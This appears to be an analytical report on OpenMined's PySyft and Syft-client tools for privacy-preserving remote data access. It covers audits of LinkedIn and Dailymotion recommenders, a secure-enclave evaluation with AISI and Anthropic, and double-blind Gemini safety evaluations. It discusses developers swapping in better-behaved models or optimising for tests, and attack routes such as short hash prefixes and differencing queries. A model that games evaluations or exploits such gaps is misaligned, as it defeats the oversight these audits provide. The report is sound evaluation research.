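In mid-2025 OpenMined added a job queue for SyftBox. Data scientists submitted code through it, and owners had to approve each job by hand, according to OpenMined's *Syft Code Queue* (2025). SyftBox still depended on a central synchronisation server run by OpenMined, and participants' email addresses were visible on the network. OpenMined's *Google Drive Guides* presents the next system, Syft-client, as a way to avoid both.

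| | PySyft 0.9 | SyftBox | Syft-client |
|---|---|---|---|
| How code reaches the owner | Connection to a server, with an optional air gap | File synchronisation through OpenMined's server | Shared folders on Google Drive |
| What the owner sets up | One or two servers | The SyftBox client | A Google account and a Python package |
| Where approved code runs | The owner's server | The owner's machine, in Docker or a separate local process | The owner's machine, in a Python virtual environment |

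### PySyft v2 and Google Drive

Syft-client is also called "PySyft v2" or just "PySyft". The "v2" name appears in a mirrored copy of the main repository's README, OpenMined's *PySyft v2*. The official package page, OpenMined's *Syft-client*, has almost the same text without that name, and OpenMined's announcement of the double-blind evaluation uses just "PySyft". Despite the "v2" name, the package's version numbers are still below 1.0. PyPI's *recent updates for syft-client* (2026) lists version 0.1.112, dated 2 April 2026, and the package page has a later version, 0.1.116. The older syft package's last stable release was 0.9.5, according to Cloudsmith's *syft*.

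According to OpenMined's *Connections*, a data scientist connects to an owner by creating an inbox and an outbox on their own Google Drive and giving the owner permission to write to them. The owner's client finds the folders and shows a pending peer request. If the owner approves it, the client creates a matching pair of folders on the owner's Drive. Neither side has to accept an incoming network connection, and they need not be online at the same time, which removes the scheduling problem that limited Duet.

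Peer approval lets the data scientist submit jobs, but the owner must still approve each one. According to OpenMined's *Data Owner Guide*, hosted on the documentation service Mintlify, the owner's client then downloads the job from Drive, checks that the two sides have compatible software versions, creates a virtual environment, installs the packages the job needs, and runs the script with a default time limit of five minutes. The version check matters because OpenMined updates the client often, with at least 13 releases on 8 October 2025 alone.

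The script refers to the dataset by name. Inside the job, the client translates that name into the private file's path. The results go into an output folder on the owner's machine, and by default the data scientist can read neither the results nor the logs. The owner can examine both and then release either one. This default is better than letting the data scientist fetch the result of any approved function, but OpenMined's quick-start example turns on automatic sharing of outputs before the job runs, which skips the inspection.

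### Does private data stay on the owner's machine?

The *Data Owner Guide* describes an option that contradicts OpenMined's promise that "Private data never leaves the data owner's machine". If the owner sets "upload_private" to true, the client copies the private files to a Google Drive folder that only the owner can open. OpenMined recommends the option for highly sensitive data. The folder keeps data scientists from opening the files, but the upload puts an unnecessary copy on Google's servers.

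Encryption would reduce that risk. *Connections* says the client encrypts private files for the owner before uploading them, so Google would store data it could not read. But OpenMined's guide to federated learning over the same Drive-based transport lists encryption as planned and says the transport relies on Google Drive's access controls for now. An owner would need to check which description fits the installed version before uploading anything. The promise holds if the owner keeps the private files off Drive and the approved code does not send them anywhere.

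OpenMined describes the jobs as running in "sandboxed Python virtual environments". A virtual environment keeps one project's packages separate from another's, but it does not stop a program from reading the user's other files or connecting to the internet. The *Data Owner Guide* mentions no technical block on either. Under its checklist, the reviewer looks for network access, attempts to read files outside the job's folder, and packages from untrusted sources. If the reviewer misses a line that sends the dataset to another server, withholding the output folder does not protect the data.

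The guide's sample review script makes such a miss more likely because it prints only a job's Python files. OpenMined's *Data Scientist Guide* shows that data scientists can also submit shell scripts, which the sample would not display. SyftBox can optionally run jobs in Docker, which could isolate them more strongly, depending on how the owner configures it.

### Approving known scripts automatically

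Syft-client also has an optional service, off by default, that approves jobs automatically. Duet's automatic handlers relied on the name that the data scientist gave a request. The new service can compare a script's hash, a short value calculated from its contents, with the hash of a script the owner has already read. Changing one character of the script changes the hash, so the data scientist cannot pass off new code under an old name.

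The protection depends on the settings. OpenMined warns that approving by filename alone would let an attacker submit any script called "main.py", but it also lets owners shorten a hash to its first six characters. Six hexadecimal characters have only about 16.8 million combinations. An ordinary laptop could generate enough variants of a malicious script to find a match in about a minute, so owners should use the full hash.

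In OpenMined's example, the owner fixes the hash of "main.py" but requires only that a second file, "params.json", be present. The data scientist can therefore change the parameters without another review. If the script averages whichever patients' values the parameters select, the data scientist can request the mean for all ten patients, then change one setting and request the mean for nine.

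## What trials with real organisations showed

OpenMined has tried its software with organisations that had something to protect, beginning with two companies whose recommendation algorithms outsiders wanted to study.

### The Christchurch Call pilot

In March 2019 a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and livestreamed the attack on Facebook. New Zealand and France responded with the Christchurch Call, in which governments and technology companies promised, among other things, to examine whether algorithms steer users towards extremist content. In September 2022 the Call's leaders announced an initiative to help outside researchers study such algorithms, with OpenMined building the software. Microsoft pledged $500,000, according to OpenMined.

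The first phase ended on 11 November 2023. *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, a case study on the UK government's website, reports that four outside researchers sent queries to LinkedIn and the French video platform Dailymotion. *Private Map-Secure Reduce*, by Wagh, Stibler and colleagues (2025), gives the fullest description. Its writers include the four people who wrote the pilot's 2024 technical report, all of whom list OpenMined as their affiliation, so this is largely the developers' account of their own system.

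LinkedIn supplied about 70 million rows. According to OpenDP, whose differential privacy library the pilot used, each row recorded the post ranked first in a user's feed during one session. Dailymotion supplied 10 million records of recommended videos. Both companies also provided mock data, and the researchers never saw the real data.

The two companies protected those rows differently. The UK case study describes every query as differentially private, with a budget that PySyft enforced automatically, but Wagh and colleagues report automatic enforcement only at LinkedIn. Dailymotion's data governance team reviewed each query by hand. The researchers added noise when they calculated how concentrated Dailymotion's recommendations were, but Wagh and colleagues describe no enforced budget there. Their account is more credible on this point because it is later and more specific. OpenMined had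 dropped PySyft's own budget engine after version 0.7, so enforcement at LinkedIn probably relied on OpenDP's library and rules written for the pilot.

OpenDP does not give the size of LinkedIn's budgets or make clear whether each one covered a single query or all of a researcher's queries. The difference matters because ten queries at ε = 1 each can add up to ε = 10, which is very weak protection.

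Twitter helped start the initiative, but there is little record of its part in the research. OpenMined's *Announcing our partnership with Twitter to advance algorithmic transparency* describes a plan to let outsiders study non-public Twitter data. They would try to reproduce Twitter's internal findings, according to OpenMined's *Syft featured in Guide on PETs in Official Statistics*. The OECD's *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* lists Twitter and Microsoft as the two companies in the pilot as first announced, but the UK case study records deployments only at LinkedIn and Dailymotion. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) mentions a similar collaboration with Twitter but gives no results from it.

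### What the four researchers found

The researchers measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every item receives the same number of recommendations and approaches 1 when one item receives nearly all of them.

| Algorithm | Gini coefficient | Share received by the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, AI ranker | 0.31 ± 0.02 | 25% |
| LinkedIn, traditional ranker | 0.28 ± 0.02 | 23% |
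| Dailymotion, algorithm A | 0.68 ± 0.03 | 75% |
| Dailymotion, algorithm B | 0.44 ± 0.04 | 48% |

Three quarters of the recommendations from Algorithm A, which handles 77% of Dailymotion's traffic, went to a tenth of the videos. The comparison with LinkedIn is less reliable because LinkedIn's data covered only the first post in each session, and because OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* describes the LinkedIn result as a spread of content across users but the Dailymotion result as a share of videos.

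The researchers also asked whether Dailymotion's algorithms amplified suggestive videos, using a company score that combined signals of violence and sexual content. Wagh and colleagues report that algorithm A recommended videos across the whole range of scores, while algorithms B and C handled only videos scoring below 0.5. According to Beers and Toner, the researchers found no disproportionate amplification of highly suggestive videos. These findings are compatible because an algorithm can recommend some suggestive videos without favouring them. But the researchers relied on Dailymotion to define the score, which is not a direct measure of the extremist content that prompted the Christchurch Call.

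At LinkedIn, posts from technology, finance and law were two to three times as common as those industries' share of American employment would predict. Wagh and colleagues present this as evidence that the system can uncover subtle algorithmic bias, but it is better evidence about who uses LinkedIn. An algorithm that treats every post alike will produce the same pattern if software engineers post more often than cleaners.

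Wagh and colleagues say that the LinkedIn queries could not have run successfully without mock data, but LinkedIn's mock data was smaller and tidier than the real data, which had long tails and many outliers. The researchers had to learn about the real data through repeated requests. Under differential privacy, every such request uses up some of the privacy budget, so poor mock data wastes that budget as well as time.

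### Searching a language model's training data

In a second project, EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, let an outside evaluator search a language model's training data without reading the documents. The evaluator checked whether the data contained information about three biological agents: the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, influenza viruses and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). These were relatively benign stand-ins for the pathogens that would worry a real auditor. The dataset held more than 200,000 documents, combining parts of two public collections with a non-public set from the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) about the three agents.

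The evaluator wrote a keyword search using mock data and submitted it for review. The search used TF-IDF, which scores a document highly for a word that appears often in it but rarely in the rest of the collection. EleutherAI ran the code, inspected the results and released only a summary. In the table, precision is the share of returned documents that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the search returned.

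| Search term | Recall | Precision | Share of the dataset returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| subtilis | 79% | 79% | 0.01% |
| influenza | 57% | 21% | 0.03% |
| RSV | 60% | 11% | 0.03% |

For RSV, the search returned about 60 documents, of which about seven were relevant, and missed about four other relevant ones. EleutherAI suggests that "subtilis" worked best because people write the name in fewer ways. Many of the documents the searches missed were about products and reagents.

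EleutherAI regards these scores as secondary because the aim was only to establish whether the data contained the agents. But when nine out of ten returned documents are irrelevant, a match is weak evidence until someone reads the documents, and only EleutherAI could read them. It could calculate the scores only because it already knew which documents were relevant. An auditor with an unfamiliar dataset would not know how much a search had missed, so EleutherAI advises evaluators to measure their method's performance before running it remotely.

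The evaluator also had to trust that EleutherAI had run the submitted code on the promised data. EleutherAI lists this as a problem for future versions of PySyft to address. It mattered little in a demonstration between partners, but a developer under investigation could remove incriminating documents before running the code.

### A secure enclave for two owners

If an evaluator sends private test questions to an AI developer, the developer can train its next model on them. If the developer instead sends its private model to the evaluator, it loses control of a copy. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods protect evaluators' secrets especially poorly.

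A secure enclave can hold both assets without revealing either owner's asset to the other. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* explains the two chip features behind this. The manufacturer burns a private key into the chip, so the owners can encrypt their data so that only that chip can decrypt it. The chip also produces a hash of the software it is running, which lets the owners check what the enclave will do with their data before they send it.

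In 2024 OpenMined tested the idea with staff from AISI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the procedure. AISI and Anthropic each set up a Datasite holding their real asset and a mock version of it. A third copy of PySyft ran inside an enclave on Microsoft's Azure cloud, using an NVIDIA H100, a processor for AI workloads. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using the mock assets and submitted it to both organisations.

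Both organisations then read and signed the code. Services run by Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the enclave's signed record of its software, a step called attestation. The Datasites sent the model and the questions to the enclave through an encrypted channel. The enclave ran the code, and the researcher received the result. The enclave then shut down and erased what remained.

The trial used public substitutes for both assets. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of CAMEL Biology, a set of questions and answers, stood in for AISI's confidential tests. The trial could therefore show that the procedure worked, but not that either organisation would trust it with a real secret.

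Beers and Toner report that the evaluation took under two hours once the assets were in the enclave. Trask and colleagues give a more precise figure of 28 minutes and 3 seconds for writing, approving and running it, with everyone on a call. Transferring the assets, running the code and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, so about 96% of the time was spent reaching agreement. The researchers planned to assess how long each organisation needed to get internal permission for the trial, which could easily take longer than the call at a large company, but they give no figure.

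### What an enclave adds to approval

In an ordinary Datasite, the owner approves the code, and the data scientist has to trust the owner to run it. With an enclave, both owners can verify which code ran, and neither can change it afterwards. This addresses half of the evaluator's worry in the EleutherAI project.

A developer could still load a better-behaved model than the one it sells. Beers and Toner list checks against such a swap as a possible future addition. An enclave also doesn't make approved code safe. If the code prints the evaluator's questions along with the scores, and the agreed policy sends the output to the developer, the developer will receive the questions. Both owners still have to read the code, and they have to trust the hardware and the attestation provider. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack earlier enclaves, including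 through side channels.

Larger models would need many enclaves working together. Trask and colleagues say future work should explore how to schedule jobs across such a cluster, track their progress and agree on who pays for them. Researchers would also have to stop attackers from inferring secrets from the timing of messages between processors.

The trial also revealed two gaps unrelated to scale. The researcher could see the model's full architecture, but a company with a private model would want to hide parts of it. Participants also wanted a simpler sign that the enclave is genuine, like the lock icon in a web browser.

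Beers and Toner say that scaling up requires significant engineering work, but that the foundational research problems are already solved. That seems too optimistic, since Trask and colleagues say timing attacks still need research.

### Real secrets in 2026

On 27 August, Google DeepMind (2026) announced the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary model, describing it as a way to stop developers from optimising their models for a test in advance. OpenMined said that the 2024 trial did not reach this milestone because it did not protect real confidential assets.

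Two organisations evaluated Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used unpublished prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. According to *Double Blind Evals* (2026), Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses.

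These evaluations are much stronger evidence than the GPT-2 trial, because both sides had something to lose. They do not show whether the approach scales, since Flash-Lite was the lightest model in a series from 2025 and Google's largest models need far more hardware.

### Has the technical obstacle fallen?

Beers and Toner, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, use the Christchurch pilot and the 2024 enclave trial to argue that the technical obstacle to outside scrutiny has largely been removed. In their view, companies can no longer treat privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive reasons to refuse access. They recommend that policymakers use the law to protect auditors from lawsuits and account suspensions, and to compel companies to accept important research that they would rather decline. Their example is the proposed US Platform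 Accountability and Transparency Act, which would require social media companies to give internal information to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had vetted.

The second measure addresses a weakness. In every deployment that Beers and Toner discuss, the owner chose which data to load and could refuse any question, and only willing companies took part. The pilots therefore provide little evidence about companies with something to hide.

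Forcing owners to grant access would create a new difficulty, though, because an owner's approval in a Datasite is both a commercial veto and the main privacy check. A law that removed the veto would need to either get someone else to read the code or let owners object on privacy grounds while stopping them from using privacy as a pretext. Vetting the project would not be enough, because a function in an approved project could still leak a user's record.

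The evidence that the obstacle has been removed is also weaker than Beers and Toner suggest. OpenMined took part in both trials, and it lists Beers and Toner's research centre among PySyft's early funders and supporters. Neither trial compared the cost of access, or the amount of information leaked, with another method. An obvious comparison would be the US government's Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, where researchers work in a secure building and staff review the results before releasing them. The reports also did not describe a test in which someone used a researcher's account to try to extract private records.

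In the *v0.8.5* release notes, OpenMined repeated its warning from the 0.7 notes that Syft was not ready for private-data pilots without OpenMined's help. The UK case study carries almost the same warning, on the same page as its claim that privacy, security and intellectual property are "no longer legitimate barriers" to oversight. Both statements can be true if OpenMined's staff are available to help, but a company using the software without them cannot assume it will get the same result.

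*Multi-center End-to-End Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (Süwer, Klemm and colleagues, 2026), a paper from outside OpenMined, compared 14 federated learning systems against five requirements for clinical research. Its assessment of OpenMined's software was mixed.

| Requirement | PySyft |
|---|---|
| Reconciling different hospitals' data formats and checking quality | Not met |
| Privacy and security controls that can be audited | Met |
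| Reusable, versioned workflows | Partly met |
| Finding suitable patients before training without exposing records | Partly met |
| Traceable approvals, versions and results | Partly met |

None of the 14 systems met all five requirements, though seven, including PySyft, fully met the privacy and security requirement. Süwer and colleagues based the scores on published descriptions and did not test the software. They were also introducing a rival system, FL-Net, which they say meets all five. The assessment is more useful for identifying missing features than for ranking the systems.

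The lack of support for reconciling data formats made little difference at LinkedIn or Dailymotion, where researchers could query each dataset separately. It matters more for national statistical agencies, which may define employment or income differently. Beers and Toner report that OpenMined was helping the agencies of the United States, Canada and Italy analyse their data jointly. OpenMined's self-reported entry in a registry of digital public goods also lists the agencies of Brazil and Uruguay as users of Syft, but does not say what they used it for.

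Beers and Toner also mention a beta programme, then recently begun, to give researchers bulk access to Reddit data. They report no findings from Reddit or from the agencies. Both projects show that institutions were interested in the software, but not how well it protected data or whether researchers got useful answers.
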